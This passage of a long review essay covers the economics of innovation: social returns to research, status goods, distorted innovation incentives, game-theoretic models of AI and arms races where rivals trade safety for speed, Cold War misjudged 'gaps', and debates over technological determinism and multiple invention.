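Other recent work suggests that societies do too little research. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of 32 papers submitted by the group's research network, concludes that returns to society are well above private returns. Dyevre (2023) estimates that a decline in public research can explain about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth between 1950 and 2017. If he is right, the United States missed out on a great deal of useful technology despite competition between companies.

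These estimates are also a reason to view status-seeking more favorably. If inventors can expect to keep only a small part of the value they create, profit alone gives them too little reason to invent, and the wish to be famous may provide some of the missing incentive.

### Harms that the averages leave out

A high average return does not show that each technology is beneficial. Suppose that nine inventions are each worth 10 to society and a tenth does 50 worth of damage. Together they are worth 40, so inventing all ten is better than inventing none. But society would get 90 if it could leave out the tenth. A high average return is a good reason not to slow down all research, but it is much weaker evidence about whether to slow down a particular kind.

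They also come from periods in which the worst possible disasters did not happen. Suppose a technology adds 1 percent to the world's output every year, but also carries a yearly risk of 1 in 500 of a catastrophe that would destroy the equivalent of ten years' output. The expected loss is 2 percent of output a year, twice the benefit. Even so, there is a 92 percent chance that no catastrophe happens in the first forty years. An economist who then looked back would find only gains, and could not tell from the records that the technology was unsafe.

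Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are the obvious candidates for such risks. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so it is hard to say how much the estimated returns should fall, or whether they should fall at all for most research. Some research, such as vaccine development, lowers the risk of catastrophe, and the averages also leave out that benefit when the catastrophe never comes. They can leave out less dramatic harms too. For example, national income includes a factory's sales but does not subtract the damage from its smoke, except where the smoke makes people less productive.

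### Research into status goods

In the patent race, competitors waste effort on the way to something useful. In *Status Effects and Negative Utility Growth* (1998), Ben Cooper and Cecilia García-Peñalosa looked at a worse possibility, in which the invention itself only helps people to outrank each other. They wanted to explain why people in several rich countries reported little or no increase in happiness after the Second World War even though they had become much richer.

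In their model, people buy two kinds of goods. Ordinary goods are useful in themselves. Status goods are purely positional: outranking a friend pleases the owner and upsets the friend by the same amount. Researchers can improve the quality of ordinary goods or the prestige of status goods, and advertising counts as a way of raising prestige. A person's well-being works out as

ln(*m*/*p*) + ln *q* − (*N* − 1) · ln φ

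where *m* is the person's income, *p* and *q* are the price and quality of ordinary goods, *N* is the number of people in the person's circle of friends, and φ is the prestige of status goods. Better ordinary goods make people better off, and more prestigious status goods make them worse off. In a circle of five friends, a 1 percent rise in prestige does about as much harm as a 4 percent fall in the quality of ordinary goods.

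The last term is negative because people can always drop out of the contest, spend all their money on ordinary goods, and rank below everyone they know. Those who keep competing spend so much on status that they are no happier than if they had dropped out, much as the ten firms used up the whole value of the patent. As status goods become more prestigious, dropping out hurts more, so everyone's well-being falls.

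This process reinforces itself because people spend a larger share of their income on a status good as it becomes more prestigious, which makes improving it more profitable. Companies therefore move researchers from ordinary goods to status goods, whose prestige then rises faster. Eventually every researcher works on status goods, ordinary goods stop improving, and all innovation makes people worse off, so well-being falls at a constant rate forever.

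Cooper and García-Peñalosa conclude that well-being always falls in the long run, but they call this result extreme. It depends on their assumption that people spend more on status goods when those goods improve, but don't spend more on ordinary goods when those improve. If better washing machines also led people to spend less on designer clothes, well-being might rise, fall or stay the same, although it would still grow more slowly than it could.

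The sharp division between the two kinds of goods is also unrealistic. An expensive car may impress the neighbours, but it also gets its owner to work, and its improvements often spread. Anti-lock brakes, once an extra on expensive cars, are now standard on cheap ones. Research also doesn't seem to be devoted entirely to status goods. Innovation Growth Lab reports that more than half of research funding in rich countries between 2015 and 2023 was relevant to the United Nations' development goals, mainly the goals for health and for industry and infrastructure. That category is broad, and some industrial research may well produce status goods, but medical research mostly does not.

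Economists also dispute the puzzle the model was meant to solve. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2008 that people in richer countries are clearly more satisfied with their lives, and that satisfaction has tended to rise as countries grow richer, although not in the United States. The model is still a useful warning that a lot of innovation need not mean a lot of progress, but it gives little reason to think that most real innovation produces little progress.

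### The direction of innovation

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, has a more moderate criticism of what companies choose to invent. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), he argues that they may do the right amount of research but the wrong kinds. They choose the most profitable projects, and the gap between profit and social value is larger in some kinds of research than in others. Suppose two projects cost the same. A dirtier engine would earn its maker 50 but be worth only 40 to society because of the pollution, while a cleaner one would earn 40 and be worth 90. The company will choose the dirtier engine. Its engineers will then know more about dirty engines, which makes the next one cheaper to develop.

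Automation is his most controversial example. Suppose a factory pays a worker $20 an hour, and the worker could produce only $15 worth of output an hour in any other available job. A machine that does the same work for $18 an hour saves the factory $2 an hour. But society spends $18 to free a worker who then produces $15, so it loses $3 an hour. Companies have a reason to invent such machines even though the machines make the whole economy slightly poorer.

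Acemoglu also discusses medicine, where others have found evidence of a similar problem. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams reported in 2015 that companies do too little research on drugs for early-stage cancer. It takes many years to show that such drugs help patients live longer, and the patent is usually running out in the meantime. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost a total of about 890,000 years of life as a result.

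If Acemoglu is right, competition pushes technology in harmful directions as well as useful ones. But taxes and subsidies could still change its direction in his model, because companies decide what to invent based on profit.

He calls his evidence that the distortions are large suggestive, because it relies on rough estimates of harms and benefits that nobody can measure precisely. The evidence on automation is mixed. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that parts of the United States whose industries adopted more robots lost jobs and wages. But Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who studied 17 countries in *Robots at Work* (2018), found that robots raised productivity and lowered prices without significantly reducing total employment, although less skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. A machine that is barely worth using today may also lead to a much better one.

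Even if markets often choose badly, governments might choose no better. Officials also have to guess how people will use an invention, and they can be wrong, as Edison was about the phonograph. Companies will also lobby them to favour their own projects. This objection is much weaker for pollution, because officials don't need to predict which kind of clean engine will succeed to know that drivers and manufacturers do not bear the full cost of dirty ones.

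## Races in which competitors cut safety to win

When structural biologists hurry, other scientists can redo the work later, but a state or company that hurries a more dangerous technology may cause an irreversible accident that harms its rivals as much as itself. Competitors may take the risk anyway if they expect to lose by waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, for example, that an AI company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. The argument's third step relies on this kind of pressure to explain why nobody can stop while the others continue, even though everyone might want the race to end. Whether that is true depends on what competitors would gain by winning, and what they would lose if a rival won or the technology went wrong.

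### One pair of rivals, two games

People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. In a version by Grace, two countries each decide whether to build weapons at a cost of 1. If only one builds, it seizes everything the other owns, worth 10. Each cell lists country A's payoff first, then country B's.

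| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A builds | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B abstains, A gains 9 by building. If B builds, A loses 1 by building too and 10 by abstaining. A should therefore build in either case, and so should B. Each then ends up 1 worse off than if neither had built.

Now suppose the weapon is an AI system that its makers may be unable to control. If either country builds it, there is a 50 percent chance that it destroys both, which costs each of them 10. Otherwise the game is the same as before. The average payoffs are now:

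| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A country that builds alone gives up 1 for an equal chance of gaining or losing 10, so it does better to abstain if the other country abstains. If the other country builds, it does better to build too, because it loses 6 instead of 10. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do.

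Grace concludes that a race whose prize may destroy the winner need not be a prisoner's dilemma. With her numbers, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent it is an assurance game, and above 90 percent neither country should build even if the other does. She stresses that she made the numbers up, and changing them moves the thresholds a great deal. If disaster meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, building alone would be a bad bet even at a 1 percent risk. If the winner took 15 and disaster still meant a loss of 10, defeat would be worse than destruction, and the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma even at a 50 percent risk.

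Politicians who favour racing often make claims about these payoffs. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance warning that if America paused to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", a claim about how bad losing would be. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which compares losing with winning unsafely. If they are right, the race may well be a prisoner's dilemma, but someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI would be much worse than a Chinese one has no reason to see it as one.

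An assurance game can still end in a race, because each side will abstain only if it trusts the other to do the same. In the second table, a country that abstains while its rival builds loses 4 more than if it had built too, while a country that builds while its rival abstains loses only 1 more than if it had abstained too. It should therefore abstain only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will. If the risk of disaster is 70 percent, it needs to be only about 29 percent sure. Leaders who become more afraid of the technology therefore need less trust in each other to abstain.

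### If the rival builds anyway

Grace's friends replied with a strong argument that if the other side will build the technology regardless, and there is any hope of surviving, it may be worth racing so that the better side wins. The second table supports them, since a country facing a rival that builds loses less by building too. This remains true if the disaster is worse, because abstaining does nothing to prevent a disaster that the rival may cause. If the disaster meant a loss of 1,000, the country would lose 501 on average by building and 505 by abstaining.

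Some economic models have similar results. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They race however large the shared catastrophe would be. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Grace's comparison of such technologies with machines that nobody would want to own is therefore incomplete, because a firm that doesn't want the machine may want even less for a rival to have it.

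The reply depends on the assumption that a second competitor adds nothing to the danger. Suppose that a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 and that its probability rises from 50 to 51 percent when both countries build. The country's expected loss is now 511 if it joins the race and 505 if it stays out. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a reason to expect such an increase. If competitors hurry from one level of capability to the next, safety researchers have less time to study the systems at each level, so they know less when the most dangerous systems arrive.

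A country could also do safety research that its rival can use. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which a player faces a rival that puts all its effort into speed. An AI that its makers failed to align has a 7 percent chance of causing doom. If the player works only on safety, it gives up any chance of winning, and the rival benefits from the research half as much as the player would. This is still the player's best choice, because letting the rival win with some protection is better than having an even chance of winning with none. Grace calls the model flawed, and its result would change if the rival ignored the research. But it shows that a country can have good reasons not to race even when its rival certainly will.

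That certainty is often missing. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online post supporting Grace's position, quotes the opposing view: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Grace observes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down, and the United States would agree.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a richer model in which one state may be ahead of the other. Each state chooses between pausing, which is safe, and racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is bad enough, both states pause whatever the other does, but they both race if losing is worse. In between, they may face an assurance game, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.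 In another case, the leader pauses because it has the most to lose, while the laggard races because this is its only chance to catch up. States have more reason to pause if they are unsure whether they could win by racing, or if winning brings a smaller advantage.

Two papers from the research organisation RAND treat the race to artificial general intelligence as different games. Abraham, Kavner and Moon give their pessimistic diagnosis in their title, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes shared existential risks. The disagreement is largely about the payoffs, which game theory cannot settle.

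### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential model of how competitors in a race decide how careful to be. Each team has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the technology first. That team then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

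A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader's capability is higher by *d*, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The laggard has two options:

- It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it on average.
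- It can overtake by choosing a level of safety just below *s* − *d*, which is worth almost *s* − *d*.

The laggard gains by overtaking if *s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the laggard a reason to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*.

When the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is full (*e* = 1), the laggard gets nothing if the leader wins. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win the race by choosing slightly less than 0.2, with almost a 20 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If the leader chose 0.3, the laggard could overtake only by giving up all safety, which would make disaster certain. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

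If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent. The laggard could still win by choosing a level just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, to it. If enmity were 0.3 or less, the leader could be completely safe. Rivalry therefore forces a leader to cut corners only when the lead is small compared with how much the laggard would hate to lose.

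In this model, the leader takes risks to stay ahead of the laggard, even though the laggard never wins. The leader could be safer if the laggard credibly promised not to overtake, and this would also help the laggard except at full enmity. But the laggard cannot make such a promise, because each team chooses its safety level only once and cannot punish a broken promise later. The model also assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than a rival's victory would be at full enmity. This makes cutting corners more attractive than it would be to teams that feared extinction more than defeat.

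### More competitors and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk for larger numbers of teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more the result depends on skill and the less a team can gain by cutting corners. With a maximum of 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
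|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every team's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. The model of Armstrong and colleagues has an exception, which occurs when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

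More surprisingly, knowing about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, has little reason to think that a small cut in safety will decide the race. If it learns that its rival is just ahead, a small cut becomes very tempting. But teams may instead learn that they are far apart and have no reason to hurry. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know everyone's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

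Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that the result about information depends on another assumption. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, but in real research the weaker team is sometimes lucky. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore give a competitor whose score is higher by *k* a chance of winning equal to

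1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*mk*))

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of winning is about 57 percent if *m* is 1 and 95 percent if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the *d*/*e* of the earlier model.

When leads are less decisive, competitors gain less by cutting corners, so they usually take fewer risks. Sharing information then also tends to make the race safer, because competitors who discover a close rival have less to gain from a small cut in safety. In one example, where a higher *m* means a more decisive lead, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Whether rivals should reveal their progress therefore depends partly on how predictable the research is, which is hard to judge beforehand. In 1939 and 1940, for instance, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb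 ranged from one pound to 44 tons.

### Leaders and laggards

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close race is always more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, let states wait until they understand a technology better, and find that a close race can be safer. The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if it is far behind. But a capable laggard that badly wants to avoid losing may gamble by deploying a technology it doesn't understand, and in that case the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. The results differ because Stafford and colleagues let a laggard win by luck, which is impossible in the earlier model because the team with the highest score always wins.

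They also find that safety improvements can backfire. Suppose two states use an old version of a weapon with a 2 percent risk of disaster because a more powerful version has a 20 percent risk. If engineers cut the newer version's risk to 10 percent, both states might start using it, and the danger would rise. This can happen only if the states were previously avoiding the riskier version, and a large enough improvement would still make everyone safer.

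In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such races. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models, two companies choose in every round between a safe method that moves them forward by 1 and an unsafe one that moves them forward by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the more often a company chooses the unsafe method, the more likely it is to lose all its winnings at the end. Players reacted to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe method more often. This supports the idea that competitors take more risks when they are behind, but the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would treat a danger to everyone.

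Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used an earlier version of this race to ask when regulation helps. They simulated a population of developers who tend to copy whoever earns more. In a short race for a large prize, suppose that careless developers work 1.5 times as fast but have a 60 percent chance of losing everything. If the prize is worth 1 for each unit of time that careful developers need to win it, the average earnings are:

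- Two careful developers share the prize and earn 0.5 each.
- Two careless developers share it sooner but usually lose it, so they earn 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 each.
- A careless developer who races a careful one earns 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the careful one earns nothing.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that made everyone careful would raise earnings from 0.3 to 0.5. If the chance of losing everything were only 20 percent, two careless developers would earn 0.6 each, so the rule would lower their earnings. At 90 percent, careful developers do so well that others copy them without a rule. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps when the risk is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above about 67 percent, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, but the simulated population still tends to become careless until the risk reaches 78 percent.

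These limits apply only to the developers' own earnings. A regulator who also cared about bystanders would want to intervene at lower levels of risk, since an accident that wipes out a company's winnings might also kill people outside it. In a long race, where the final prize is far off, developers earn most of their income along the way, and careful ones do better.

### Rivals that can respond to each other

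AI companies can keep adjusting their speed in response to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a steady speed *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. While the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits at any moment, and the danger increases as that gap widens. The firms can avoid a disaster by pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without halting development. In this model, they would advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

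A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). The danger increases during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective disaster rate, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same to the firms. If this rate is lower than the extra growth, racing is worth the risk and the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is higher than (1 − *g*)α, racing is unstable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these two values, both racing and pacing can last.

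For example, if *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At an effective disaster rate of 0.9, both firms would prefer pacing, but a firm that starts slightly ahead and slows down against a rival determined to race ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had kept racing. As in the assurance game, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, and so does patience, because patient firms care more about the growing dangers of a long race.

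Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually increases the danger, because the teams in their model could use it only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. The firms in this model can also use it to check that their rival is still pacing. Rivals who want to cooperate should therefore usually prefer openness, while those with no hope of cooperating may be safer not knowing how close they are.

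Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition could speed up AI development. In his example, three AI companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. The companies race even though a catastrophe would hurt them too, because each bears only part of the danger its own speed adds and hopes to win a larger share of the market by arriving early. If they all published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in his model they would slow to the same pace without the rule.

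The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose how strongly the companies respond to competition so that they would race at that speed. His results are therefore an estimate of what a common rule could achieve if companies race this way, but they are not evidence that companies will.

### Racing against an imaginary lead

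All these models leave out the fact that competitors can be badly wrong about each other, which mattered a great deal in the Cold War. In 1955, Soviet bombers flew past spectators at an air show near Moscow, circled out of sight and flew past again. American officials concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range bombers than the United States, and the supposed "bomber gap" became an argument for building more American ones. From 1956, photographs taken by American U-2 spy planes showed far fewer bombers at Soviet airfields than the officials had feared.

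A similar mistake followed with missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their error, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. As Emery-Xu and colleagues explain, Khrushchev had hoped the United States would give up if it thought it was far behind, but it built missiles faster.

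The Americans kept building missiles after learning that the Soviets had no lead, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Fear of a Soviet lead may have started the buildup, but it cannot explain why the buildup continued. Other motives must have mattered by then, such as wanting a lead of their own or protecting the jobs and budgets that the programme had created. It may therefore be easier to prevent a race by correcting a mistake early than to stop one that has already begun.

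Governments also underestimate their rivals' progress, as the United States did with Soviet satellites before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority. The United States launched its own satellite within four months of Sputnik. These cases are a reason to check claims about a rival's progress, not to assume that every rival is weak.

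The most consequential mistake of this kind may have been overestimating Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one, feared that Germany would succeed first. One of them, Edward Teller, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some of them remained uneasy until the first test in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier without coming close to a bomb. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to take the German threat seriously. In 1947 Newsweek quoted him as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

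## Does technology arrive in a fixed order?

Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb believed that somebody else would soon build one if they refused. They were wrong about Germany, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. That gap is poor evidence of how long Soviet physicists would have taken without the American project. Soviet spies had obtained detailed plans of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Hiroshima had also shown the Soviet government that such a weapon worked.

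The argument's third step is that abstaining changes nothing because a rival will step in. This depends on whether somebody else would soon have made the same invention. People who believe that somebody would have often also believe that technology develops in a roughly fixed order, whoever does the inventing.

### Four views of the bicycle

In 1817 the German inventor Karl von Drais built a two-wheeled wooden machine that riders pushed along with their feet. In the 1860s French makers added pedals to the front wheel. One turn of the pedals turned the wheel once, so makers enlarged the wheel to make the bicycle faster, until riders sat about five feet above the road and were liable to fly over the handlebars. In 1885 John Kemp Starley's Rover used a chain to drive the back wheel, so both wheels could be small. Most bicycles since then have looked roughly like the Rover.

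Technological determinism covers claims that technology develops by its own logic, or that it shapes society more than society shapes it. In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) defended one version, arguing that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so societies must master the hand mill before the steam mill, and steam before electricity. On this view, nobody could have made the Rover bicycle before manufacturers could produce light steel tubes and accurate chains. Once they could, something like it was bound to appear in any society that wanted such machines.

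Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner were interested in whether anyone controls inventions, more than in the order they arrive. Ellul argued in the 1950s that people in modern societies adopt the most efficient method almost automatically, so they hardly choose it. Winner added in 1977 that people then adjust their aims to suit their tools. Suppose employers in a town start hiring people who live ten miles away, because they can cycle to work. Someone who would rather live out there and walk can no longer compete for those jobs. The town now depends on bicycles, although nobody decided that it should.

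The historian Thomas Hughes thought that people have the most control over a technology while it is new. As it spreads, it gains what he called momentum, because factories, skills, rules and careers come to depend on its staying the same. Bicycle designs, for example, varied widely in the 1870s. In 1933 Francis Faure lay back on a recumbent bicycle and broke the record for the distance cycled in an hour. The following year, cycling's governing body adopted a definition of a racing bicycle that excluded recumbents.

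In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed the main rival to determinism, the social construction of technology. They argued that different groups understand the same object differently, and that a design becomes settled once the groups that matter agree that it solves their problems. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because riding it was dangerous and impressive, while many women and older men saw only the danger. Air-filled tyres were first introduced to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders using them began to win races. In this account, the success of the Rover safety bicycle depended on who wanted to ride and why, as well as on what engineers could make.

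Dafoe suggested in 2015 using "determinism" for any claim that stresses technology's independence from what people want, or its influence on how they live. Someone can accept either kind of claim without the other. The political scientist Bruce Bimber wanted a stricter definition, under which technology alone causes social practices. Martin comments that hardly any historian of technology believes this stricter version.

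Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics may both be right, because they work at different scales. A historian who studies one workshop in the 1880s finds people arguing about wheels, while one who compares continents over a century finds that nearly every industrial country ended up with bicycles, railways and electric light. Dafoe thinks that military and economic competition gradually removes many of the differences. But part of the similarity may come from using broader terms at larger scales, since "a two-wheeled vehicle" covers the high-wheeler, the Rover and the recumbent.

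### The case for a fixed order

In an essay for Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues compare technology to a tree that people discover rather than design. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could invent the telescope, and Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions tend to follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. For example, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray brought nearly identical telephone designs to the patent office. Barnett and colleagues also estimate from Nvidia's chip sales that there was first enough computing power to train a language model like GPT-4 around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

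Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention does not depend on any one inventor and is inevitable once the preconditions are in place. Merton went further and regarded discoveries that only one person had made as the exceptions that needed explaining. Kelly (2010) goes further still and concludes that if technology really converges in this way, a rerun of history should produce the same inventions in a very similar order.

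Heilbroner also pointed out that inventors rarely leap far ahead of their time. Nobody tried to get power from atoms in 1700, for example. Inventors need other people's skills as well as knowledge. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven device in ancient times, but a useful engine needs large iron cylinders that fit their pistons, and James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had trouble getting these even in the eighteenth century. Heilbroner called this evidence suggestive but not proof. He also thought that rewards and government policy influence where technology advances. Interchangeable parts, for example, appeared in France and then independently in England, but they caught on only in America, where labour was expensive and the government supported them.

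The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more cautious claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A capability is something like flying or curing an infection, which several different machines or drugs might provide. The conjecture does not specify when capabilities will arrive or in what order. Bostrom argues that people should try to change the order so that protective technologies arrive before the dangers they protect against.

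### Prerequisites leave many orders open

Even when some inventions require others, they can arrive in many different orders. Suppose two separate lines of research each lead to three inventions, and each invention requires the one before it in its line. People could finish either line before starting the other, or switch between them, so there are 20 possible orders. If each line had ten inventions, there would be 184,756.

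In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago writes that he sees no reason in principle why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. He compares this to building bigger shields, which doesn't require building bigger arrows first. He concedes that most technologies depend on earlier ones, and that it is unsurprising when several clever people notice the same opportunity at once. Drago co-founded a company to build AI that helps workers rather than replacing them, so he has as much of a commercial interest in this dispute as his opponents do.

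The Americas offer a rough test, because people there had almost no contact with the rest of the world for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues observe that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farms, street grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and professional soldiers. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

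The similarities are striking, but they come from a small sample. The Spanish hadn't invented most of these things. Zero, for instance, had come to Europe from India through the Arab world. Societies across Europe and Asia borrowed so much from each other that they provide fewer independent cases than there are societies.

The order also differed within the Americas. People in the Andes were working metal more than three thousand years ago, but the Incas later ran an empire with knotted cords instead of writing as we usually understand it. The Maya wrote for centuries before metalworking reached them. Neither technology required the other, so people acquired them in either order or went without one.

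Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica also put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals suitable for pulling carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs. The lack of strong animals probably still made wheels less valuable, particularly in mountains or forests. But that explanation also counts against a fixed order, because it means a society's surroundings affect which inventions are worth pursuing.

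A determinist could answer that wheels are now common in Mexico. Drago objects that a theory that allows any delay can never be proved wrong, and that borrowing a technology is different from inventing it. His objection works against the claim that every technology eventually arrives, which is nearly impossible to test. But Barnett and colleagues also say that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place, which can be tested.

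An invention can be technically possible long before anyone makes it, and the bicycle is a likely example. Drais's machine was mostly wood, and a medieval wheelwright could probably have made something like it. Cranks were also an old idea, yet more than forty years passed before French makers put pedals on the machine. Bad roads may explain some of the delay, since a bicycle is hard to ride in deep mud. GPT-4 came only two years after there was enough computing power for it, but its developer was well funded and already knew what it wanted, and many inventors are not in that position.

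### How often people invent the same thing

Ogburn and Thomas's list proves that simultaneous invention happens but cannot show how common it is, because it leaves out inventions that only one person made. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter instead took about 190 historically important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looked for rival inventors of each.

He found them for 105 inventions, or 55 percent. That count includes rivals who only described a workable idea or made a serious attempt to build it. For 72 inventions, or 38 percent, at least one rival succeeded or came close. These rates are high and varied little by decade or type of invention. But they are well below what Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, which is that independent teams invented almost every significant technology at nearly the same time.

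Scientists duplicate ordinary discoveries far less often. The economist Matt Clancy reviewed the evidence in *How common is independent discovery?* and estimated a 2 to 3 percent chance that somebody else makes the same scientific discovery at about the same time. In a 1966 survey, for example, 1.2 percent of scientists said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance for a whole project was about 2.5 percent. For patents, Clancy estimates very roughly that later inventors repeat up to 8 percent of inventions within a decade.

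He then asks how long an idea would stay missing if its discoverer had given up. Suppose that a project takes a year and that the chance of somebody else finishing it is the same every year. He uses 10 percent to illustrate this chance for an important idea. The table extends his calculation to longer periods.

| | Chance per year | Still missing after 20 years | Still missing after 50 years | Average wait |
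|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patent | 0.8% | 85% | 67% | 125 years |
| Typical paper | 2.5% | 60% | 28% | 40 years |
| Important idea | 10% | 12% | 0.5% | 10 years |

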